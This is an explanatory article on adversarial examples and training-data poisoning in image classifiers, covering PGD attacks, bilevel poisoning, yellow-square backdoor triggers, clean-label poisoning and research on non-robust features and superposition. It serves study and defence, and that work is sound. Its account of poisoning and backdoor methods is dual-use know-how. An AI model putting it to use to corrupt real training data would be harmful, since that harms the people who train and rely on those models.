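# Adversarial examples and training-data poisoning: how the two attacks are related

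## What are adversarial examples and data poisoning?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker changes or adds training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Most of the early research on both attacks in neural networks used image classifiers, and one small image classifier is enough to define them.

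### A classifier and its loss

The example in this section is a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including airplane, frog and ship. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 labelled images widely used in this literature. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives a list x of 3,072 numbers. It returns a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The network's weights, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities from x.

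The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives a frog picture a probability of 0.9 for "frog", the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the training images. Each step computes the gradient with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves the weights a little way against it. The gradient can also be computed with respect to x while the weights stay fixed, and it then shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the image's 3,072 colour values.

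Every possible image falls in the region of some class, and the decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two classes tie for the highest score. A network also has this boundary in its feature space. A feature is any quantity computed from the input that a model can use to predict the label. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) follows common usage in applying the term feature space to the activations of the network's last layer before the output. In the paper's CIFAR-10 network, that layer reduces an image to 193 numbers. Only a linear step remains after this layer, so a boundary that may be very irregular in the space of raw pixels is flat in feature space. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can also be close together in feature space.

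### The attack on a trained model

In the test-time attack the weights stay fixed. The attacker has an image x with label y and looks for a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 small changes to add to it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value and ε is the budget, the most that any value may move. The attack succeeds if the network's top class for x + δ is no longer y. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, say "ship" for a frog, lowers the loss for "ship" instead.

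Nobody can try every δ. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 colour values.
3. Keep only its signs. Raise a value by a fixed step α where the slope is positive, and lower it by α where the slope is negative.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep every value within the range a real image can have.
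5. Return to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size α = 2, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose one green value is 120, so it must stay between 112 and 128. The random start moves it to 123. If the slope is positive at every step, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays at 128 for the remaining steps.

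An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε and needs less computation. Even this attack can make a network misclassify most images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to recognize handwritten digits, and its accuracy on test images fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack, although the allowed change to each pixel was much larger there, at 0.3 of the full brightness range.

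PGD climbs to a local peak of the loss, and a higher peak could exist elsewhere within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence falls short of a guarantee. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget, is in general intractable to compute. An attack gives only an upper bound on it.

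*RobustBench* is a public ranking of models by robust accuracy, and it helped to standardise the budget that most image papers now quote, 8/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They took both budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. For example, a picture of a frog still plainly shows a frog after its values move by eight levels. They also rank models against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, with a budget of 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so the two budgets allow quite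 different attacks.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's own set of attacks produces at that size. This objection is serious when an attacker has to get an image past a detector. It matters less when 8/255 is used to compare models, because that requires only that the perturbation leave the right answer unchanged.

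### The attack on the training data

A poisoner acts before the weights exist. The attacker chooses some training data, the victim trains on it in good faith, and the quality of the attack depends on the weights that result. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as a problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation:

choose poisons P to maximise L(V, θ\*)
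where θ\* minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) over θ

Here D is the clean training data and V is a set of clean images that the attacker sets aside to measure the damage. The second line is the victim's ordinary training run, which is nested inside the first. Each candidate for P gives a new θ\*, so checking it takes a whole training run.

A gradient would spare the guessing, but consider what it has to measure. Nudge one colour value in one training image. The nudge alters the weight update at the first step that uses the image. The weights are now slightly different, so the next update is slightly different too, and the effect runs on through every later step until training ends. Each further use of the image adds another such trail. The slope of the final loss with respect to that colour value z is a sum over all the steps t of training:

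dL/dz = Σₜ (effect of the weights at step t on the final loss) × (direct effect of z on the weights at step t)

To compute the first factor, the attacker must work backwards through all the training after step t, so exact poisoning requires differentiating through the entire training run. Ordinary software does this by storing every intermediate result, which would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

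Attackers have a shortcut with simpler models, because the best weights satisfy known equations that the attacker can differentiate directly. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, judged this impractical for deep networks because it takes too much computation and the gradients are unstable. Attackers of deep networks mostly used approximations instead. One approximation drops the two-level problem and runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the training images. A later section describes the results.

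Engstrom and colleagues did compute the exact gradient. Their method saves the state of training at a few points and replays the steps in between as needed, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The first gradients were useless, many of them infinite, because tiny changes in the data caused abrupt changes in the outcome of training. They had to modify the network and its training until the outcome varied smoothly. Then, by altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), they cut accuracy on ordinary test images from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits. The poisoned images were less effective against a model trained the standard way, but still cut its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. Deep networks had looked fairly hard to poison in this way, but much of that apparent robustness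 now seems to have come from attackers' difficulty with the optimisation.

### Three aims, and the question of labels

The attack just described is availability poisoning, which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Changing the first line of the two-level problem gives targeted poisoning. In this attack, the attacker picks one test image, such as a photograph of an airplane, and wants the network to classify it as a frog while handling all other images as before, so that the victim's accuracy figures look normal.

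A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, the attacker might paste a small yellow square into the corner of a few hundred training images and label them all "frog". The network learns its normal task, but it also learns to call any picture with the square a frog. In their survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to Gu and colleagues (2017), who used a yellow sticker on a stop sign to make a traffic-sign classifier report a speed limit.

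Poisons also differ in their labels. A mislabelled poison has a label that a person would see is wrong, and the crudest kind is an unaltered image with its label swapped. A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct. The difference matters most for targeted attacks, because an attacker who controls the labels can add the airplane photograph to the training set as a "frog" and let the network memorise it. Shafahi and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker does not control the labels. The attacker could leave an altered picture of a frog on the web, wait for a data-collecting program to pick it up, and rely on an honest annotator to label it "frog".

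A poisoner is limited by the share of the training set they control and by how much they can change each item. Some attacks change a few items heavily and others change many items slightly, which makes their results hard to compare. Engstrom and colleagues altered 2.5% of the images but set no limit on changes to pixels and labels. Clean-label availability attacks on deep networks have made small changes to a large share of the training set, sometimes all of it. Cinà and colleagues call altering so much of the data a very demanding assumption when many people contribute to the dataset. They are right about scraped or crowdsourced collections, but the assumption is more plausible when a single party supplies the whole dataset.

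### What each attacker has to reach

| Attack | Changes in training | Changes at test time | What must be true at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Nothing | The input, within the budget | The attacker can alter the input before the model receives it |
| Availability poisoning | Some or all of the training data | Nothing | Ordinary inputs are enough |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training data | Nothing | The chosen input arrives in the form the attacker planned for |
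| Backdoor | Some training data, or the whole training run | The input, by adding the trigger | The input carries the trigger |

A backdoor attacker needs access both at training time, to poison the data, and at test time, to put the square on a picture. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, so it cannot use adversarial examples or backdoors, but it can send emails that end up in the filter's training data. Targeted poisoning requires the attacker to know the target in advance, however, and an attack built around one photograph may fail on another photograph of the same airplane.

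The attackers also differ in what they can know. The maker of an adversarial example targets a finished model and may be able to copy it or at least query it. A poisoner targets a model that has not been trained yet, so poisoners usually compute the poison on a crafting model and hope that it also works on the victim model trained later. An attack that is computed on one model and works on another trained separately is said to transfer. Test-time attackers also depend on transfer when they cannot see inside the model they want to fool.

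### Where the two attacks came from

Both attacks are older than the deep-learning boom. Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. They date the first poisoning attacks, which targeted spam filters, malware detectors and network traffic monitors, to 2006–2010.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov gave the two-level problem its modern form in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine is a classifier that draws the boundary leaving the widest margin between two classes, and its best solution satisfies equations of the convenient kind mentioned above. The researchers started with a handwritten 7 labeled "1" and altered the image along the gradient that increased the error on held-out digits, retraining the classifier as they went. The lower stroke of the 7 slowly straightened.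 Adding one such image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Gradient-based test-time attacks appeared the next year in two papers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online four years later, tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score and projected the result back whenever it moved too far from the original file, which is PGD without the sign step. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, found changes that were almost invisible, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, perturbations with a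 typical size of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise of size 1 left about half the answers correct. Perturbations made for one network also fooled a smaller, separately trained network on 20% of images, while somewhat larger random noise fooled it on none.

Security researchers had treated attacks at training and at test time as one subject since 2006, and Biggio published a landmark paper on each within about a year. The two literatures largely separated when deep learning arrived. By 2020 Croce and colleagues had counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, while Shafahi and colleagues found in 2018 that poisoning of deep networks had been "rarely studied". Deep-learning researchers also tend to date the subject from their own discovery. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and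 colleagues with the first observation of adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli had called that starting date the field's primary misconception eight years earlier.

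## Why can changes too small to see have large effects, at test time and in training?

A classifier adds up evidence from thousands of numbers, so a change that is tiny in each number can still be large in the total. The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph by a weight and adds the products:

s(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

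Suppose a positive score means "frog", a negative score means "ship", and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. To make a frog pass for a ship, an attacker lowers by 8/255 each value that has a positive weight and raises the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 1.93. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.035.

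With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a score of 1 means a 73% probability that the image shows a frog. The aligned change cuts this to 28%, while the random one changes it by less than a percentage point.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model with n input values and an average weight of size m, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single value moves by more than ε. They tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by a quarter of the brightness range. A network trained on images with random noise still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial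 examples, about as many as one trained without noise. Adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations against the current model at every step, reduced this error rate to 18%.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the gap between random and chosen directions holds for linear classifiers in general. If the input has d numbers, random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √d to change the answer. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, which is the ratio of 1.93 to 0.035. An attacker who can choose the direction freely only within a random 1% of the dimensions still needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one.

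Neural networks are not linear, but the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes them as roughly linear near ordinary images. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer points almost along the gradient, and the decision boundary is far away in most random directions. Many networks consist of a great number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding every point where a straight line through input space passes from one piece to the next. Lines in adversarial directions crossed more pieces than lines in random directions, which the paper treats as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute the idea that an image and its adversarial example lie on the same piece, but the effects of small changes can still add up across many pieces, as long as the slopes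 mostly keep their signs.

An attack succeeds when its budget exceeds the differences that the classifier relies on. Having many inputs is not enough to make a classifier fragile, because the score of a clean image is also a sum over 3,072 values. If we measure each colour value from the midpoint between the average frog and the average ship, a typical frog that differs from the midpoint by 0.1 in every value, in the direction of the weights, has a score of about 6.1, and the attack only reduces it to 4.2. If the frog differs by 0.02, or about five of the 255 levels, its score is 1.2, and the attack succeeds by taking it to −0.7.

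### One toy example, attacked from both sides

A real image offers large differences between classes as well as faint ones, and a toy example can have one of each. Let an input be two numbers (a, b), with frogs at (1, 0.1) and ships at (−1, −0.1). The classifier computes two features, a and 10b, so in feature space frogs are at (1, 1) and ships at (−1, −1). Training sets the weights to half the difference between the class means in feature space:

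w = ½ [(1, 1) − (−1, −1)] = (1, 1)

The score is the dot product of the weights and the features, which is a + 10b. A clean frog scores 2 and a clean ship scores −2.

Now attack a test input. Moving a frog's b down by 0.25 puts it at (1, −0.15), with features (1, −1.5), and the score becomes

(1, 1) · (1, −1.5) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

The classifier calls it a ship. The same move in a would have left the score at 1.75.

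The quantity 10b is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the label on ordinary data but a perturbation within the budget can reverse the prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the formal definition, which scores a feature by the average of its value times the label, where the label is +1 or −1. In the toy example, a and 10b both score 1 on clean data. The worst change of 0.25 lowers the score of a to 0.75 and the score of 10b to −1.5.

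Next, leave the test inputs alone and poison the training data. The poisoner moves b by 0.25 towards the other class in every training item and keeps the labels. Training frogs are now at (1, −0.15) and training ships at (−1, 0.15). In feature space the class means are (1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5), so training produces the weights (1, −1.5). The victim has no reason to worry, since a training frog now scores 3.25, more than before the attack. But a clean frog still has the features (1, 1), and its score is

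(1, −1.5) · (1, 1) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

Every clean frog comes out as a ship, and every clean ship as a frog.

If someone then swaps the labels of the poisoned set, so that each altered frog is labeled a ship and each altered ship a frog, the weights change sign to (−1, 1.5). A clean frog scores 0.5, which is correct, even though every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. The large number a now counts toward the wrong class, but the altered b of each item matches its new label, and b has the larger weight. Ilyas and colleagues did much the same with real photographs, as the next section describes.

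| What changes | Weights after training | Features of a test frog | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | Frog |
| The test input | (1, 1) | (1, −1.5) | −0.5 | Ship |
| The training data | (1, −1.5) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | Ship |
| Both | (1, −1.5) | (1, −1.5) | 3.25 | Frog |
| The training data, with labels swapped | (−1, 1.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Frog |

A change of 0.25 would be easy to see in a photograph. The toy example needs such a large change because it has only one faint number, and an attacker with thousands of them can change each one much less. If we train by the same rule directly on the colour values of the earlier photographs, whose classes differ from the midpoint by 0.02 in every value, the weights have size 0.02, as assumed at the start. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is enough to move every training value past the midpoint, so each weight changes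 sign and shrinks to about 0.011. The score of a clean frog then falls from 1.2 to −0.7, the same score that the test-time attack produced.

### A score as a comparison with the training data

The two attacks give the same number because the score compares the test input with the training inputs. Write φ(x) for the features of x and yₙ for the label of the nth of N training items, +1 for a frog and −1 for a ship. With equally many of each, half the difference between the class means is the average of yₙφ(xₙ), and the score becomes

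s(x) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ φ(xₙ) · φ(x)

Each dot product measures how similar the test input is to one training item in feature space, and each training item pulls the score towards its own label in proportion to that similarity. A test-time attacker changes φ(x), while a poisoner changes the φ(xₙ). Either can make the similarity between a frog and the training frogs negative, but if both make the same change, the two changes cancel out, as the table shows.

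Many other training rules lead to sums of this kind. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the representer theorem, which states that the best weights of a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights are always a weighted sum of the training items. Researchers apply the theorem to a deep network's last layer by treating the layer's inputs as fixed features. The toy's rule, which takes the weights from the class means, is also close to what deep networks learn. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers well past the point where they fit their data. The last-layer weights converged to the class means, and the networks increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) calls the pattern well documented for training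 sets with equal numbers in each class.

The formula also shows that the test-time attacker has to move only one item, while the poisoner has to shift an average over N. If the poisoner alters only a share p of the toy's training set, the second weight is 1 − 2.5p and a clean frog scores 2 − 2.5p, which is negative only when p exceeds 80%. This is one reason clean-label availability attacks have tended to alter so much of the training set. But the threshold depends on the training rule. If the poisoned data included just one clean frog and one clean ship, a support vector machine, which chooses the widest margin, would ignore b and classify clean inputs correctly.

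The toy example holds the features fixed, but a real network learns φ from the same data that the poisoner has altered. In the poisoned toy set, a still separates the classes perfectly, so a real network could learn a and drop b. A clean frog would then score 1 and the poison would fail. For the poison to work, training must lead the victim network to rely on b, and the poisoner has to use a crafting model to predict whether it will.

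*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) extended the comparison to networks that learn their features. Here, two inputs are similar if small changes to the weights affect the network's output on both in similar ways, and the theorem adds up this similarity over training. The trained network's output on a new input is then approximately a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training items. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) points out that the coefficient on each training item also depends on the new input, which makes the sum hard to interpret. Under this result, a poisoner who alters a training image changes that image's own term and, by changing the course of training, the similarities in all the other terms.

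### Two ways of measuring distance

The toy multiplies b by ten without giving a reason. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which such a factor arises from the data. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. Fitting this model by maximum likelihood gives the rule

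answer = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

The factor Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight. Suppose the means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) as before, and the variance is 1 in a and 0.01 in b. The weights are then 1/1 = 1 for a and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for b, which gives the same score as in the toy example, a + 10b.

This rule is right to use b. It classifies 92% of clean inputs correctly, while a alone would give 84%. But it measures change in standard deviations, a measure known as the Mahalanobis distance:

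d(δ) = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Moving a by 0.25 shifts it a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving b by 0.25 shifts it two and a half. The attacker is limited only in Euclidean length, so both moves count equally against the limit. Under the worst perturbation of length 0.25, the accuracy of the full rule falls from 92% to 36%, while the accuracy of the rule that uses only a falls from 84% to 77%. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the damage is determined by the mismatch between Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance, which measures a move relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For a fixed total variance, an attacker can increase the loss least when the data spread equally in every direction, because the Mahalanobis distance is then a constant multiple of the Euclidean distance.

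They analysed only test-time attacks, but a poisoner can exploit the same mismatch. Suppose the poisoner moves each training example by 0.25 in b, towards the other class. The fitted mean for frogs becomes (1, −0.15), the variances do not change, and the weights become (1, −15). Accuracy falls to 39% on clean inputs but rises to 96% on the poisoned data, so a victim who tests the model on held-out data from the same poisoned source would think it had improved.

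Adversarial training changes the distance that the model uses. In the Gaussian model it learns the same means but replaces the covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ) I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ falls as the budget grows. At λ = 10, for example, the variance assigned to b rises from 0.01 to about 0.14, while the variance assigned to a rises only from 1 to about 1.19. The weight on b drops from ten times the weight on a to slightly less than the weight on a. The trained model now treats b as too uncertain to rely on, although b remains as informative on clean data as it ever was.

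The model also helps explain why perturbations tend to look like noise. The quickest way to raise a + 10b is to move along (1, 10), almost entirely in b, whereas the line between the class means runs along (1, 0.1). The angle between these directions is 79 degrees, so perturbing a ship hardly makes it look more like a frog. With the adversarially trained weights at λ = 10, the angle shrinks to 35 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which fits an earlier observation that the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

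Photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds, so the analysis shows only that accurate training can produce fragile models. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images contain predictive features as faint as b. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed that vulnerability could have other causes, and later work has examined one of these, wrong labels in the training data.

### Features that share dimensions

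The toy and the Gaussian model have as many dimensions as features. A network may have more features to represent than a layer has dimensions, and it can then store them only in directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this arrangement, called superposition, and suggested that it could help explain adversarial examples. Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i on some input and vᵢ its direction, a vector of length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it receives

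zⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose fifty features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. If the attacker changes the strength of each by 0.1, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative, the reading of feature j rises by 0.5. If the directions were random, the reading would typically move by about 0.07. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3,072 colour values, with features in place of pixels.

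Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features were active. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. To test the reverse, they trained the networks adversarially. The robust networks stored fewer features, and in the pair they compared in detail, the robust network had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, which dipped when features paired off in opposite directions. Many robust networks also resisted attack better than their remaining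 superposition would suggest.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment to find out which features adversarial training discards. Thirty of the 100 features had large values and seventy had small ones, to imitate robust and non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the seventy weak features. This links superposition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design made the result likely. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker's budget, set at a tenth of the average input length, was around 1. A single perturbation could therefore mask any weak feature, so the networks gained little by storing them.

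Evidence from full-sized networks is harder to get, because nobody has a list of their true features. Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Less superposition would make activations easier to rebuild, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reply that the proxy has untested confounds, which weaken its link to the number of features and how much they interfere.

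*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different proxy for superposition and got a different result. It estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity spreads over its dictionary. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut this number by up to half in the early layers and raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, adversarial training tended to raise the number when the task was easy or the network wide, and to lower it when the task was hard or the network narrow. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, robust networks should have less of it throughout. However, the estimate depends on how well the autoencoder recovers features, and an even spread of activity is not the same as overlap between directions, so the difference in results may come partly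 from how superposition was measured.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown features by studying the directions that a network's last layer assigns to its classes, which can be read from the weights. They built small networks that had to fit many classes into few dimensions, and derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between those directions. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

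They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary. The frog-and-ship toy shows that it is not, since the toy is vulnerable even though its two features have a dimension each and do not overlap. It is still unknown how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Reducing overlap in this layer therefore did not make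 the networks robust, so their vulnerability must come largely from somewhere else, perhaps from overlap in earlier layers or from non-robust features in the images.

All of these experiments attacked trained models, but one result is also relevant to poisoning. Stevinson and colleagues made attacks on one small network and tried them on others that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. A poison computed on a crafting model would likewise need the victim model to arrange its features similarly. But the poison would also change the correlations in the training data, so it might disturb the arrangement it depends on.

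## Do adversarial perturbations carry real information about classes?

The toy classifier in the previous section was fragile because it relied on a faint number that predicted the class. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether photographs contain such numbers too. They took photographs of other things, perturbed them towards "frog", and trained a new network to label them as frogs. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, they would not help the new network learn to recognise real frogs.

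### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

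E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. The feature 10b in the toy example is one such feature.

Ordinary training favors features only for how well they predict the class. If a faint pattern in the pixels predicts "frog" as well as the animal's outline does, both reduce the loss equally, so training does not favor the outline.

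### Training on relabelled images

The experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the clean training images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation, of Euclidean length at most 0.5, that makes the network classify the image as t.
4. Label the perturbed image t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

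The new training set looks mislabelled to a person because the perturbations are nearly invisible. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly. When they chose each target according to the image's original class, it classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, and got 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with targets based on the original class, and 96.6% with normal training.

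Fixed targets make a harder test than random ones. Each image gets the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog" and every frog is labeled "horse". A network can fit this training set by recognizing the visible animals and learning the shifted labels, but it will then classify a clean frog as a horse. It can classify a clean frog correctly only if it has learned to recognize frogs from the perturbations, even though the visible animals are paired with the wrong labels. With random targets, the visible animals don't predict the label, so even a weak signal in the perturbations has no conflicting signal to overcome.

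With fixed targets, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label, which it would have learned from the visible animals, for only 16.2%. The faint patterns had more influence than the visible ones. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using an adversarially trained network to craft the perturbations. Perturbations of this size seldom change such a network's output, so they should add little that predicts the new label. A network trained on that dataset gave the true label for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The 43.7% therefore depends on what the perturbations contain and does not come from the relabelling itself.

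Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-target dataset to study transfer. They had computed its perturbations on a ResNet-50, a common image network, and they trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. If two networks rely on the same faint features, a perturbation of those features will fool both, and each can learn from perturbations made on the other. Five architectures are a small sample, but the relationship also held when a transfer counted only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen answer.

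### Could visible features have leaked in?

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment and the team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). One worry was that the perturbations might also contain a trace of robust features, such as a slight shift in overall colour, and that the new network had learned from it.

The reply illustrates the problem with a robust feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by at most 0.1. When the images are relabelled at random, the product of feature and label averages zero. Perturbing each image towards its new label raises the average to 0.1, a small but consistent signal that a network could learn. If the labels are all swapped instead, the average starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. Because the average is still negative, a network that learned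 from this feature would associate it with the wrong class and be less accurate on clean images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a model could learn from the trace of robust features. Goh took ten features from a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Because the features were linear, Goh could prove that they resist perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. A linear model trained on the random-target dataset using only these ten features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

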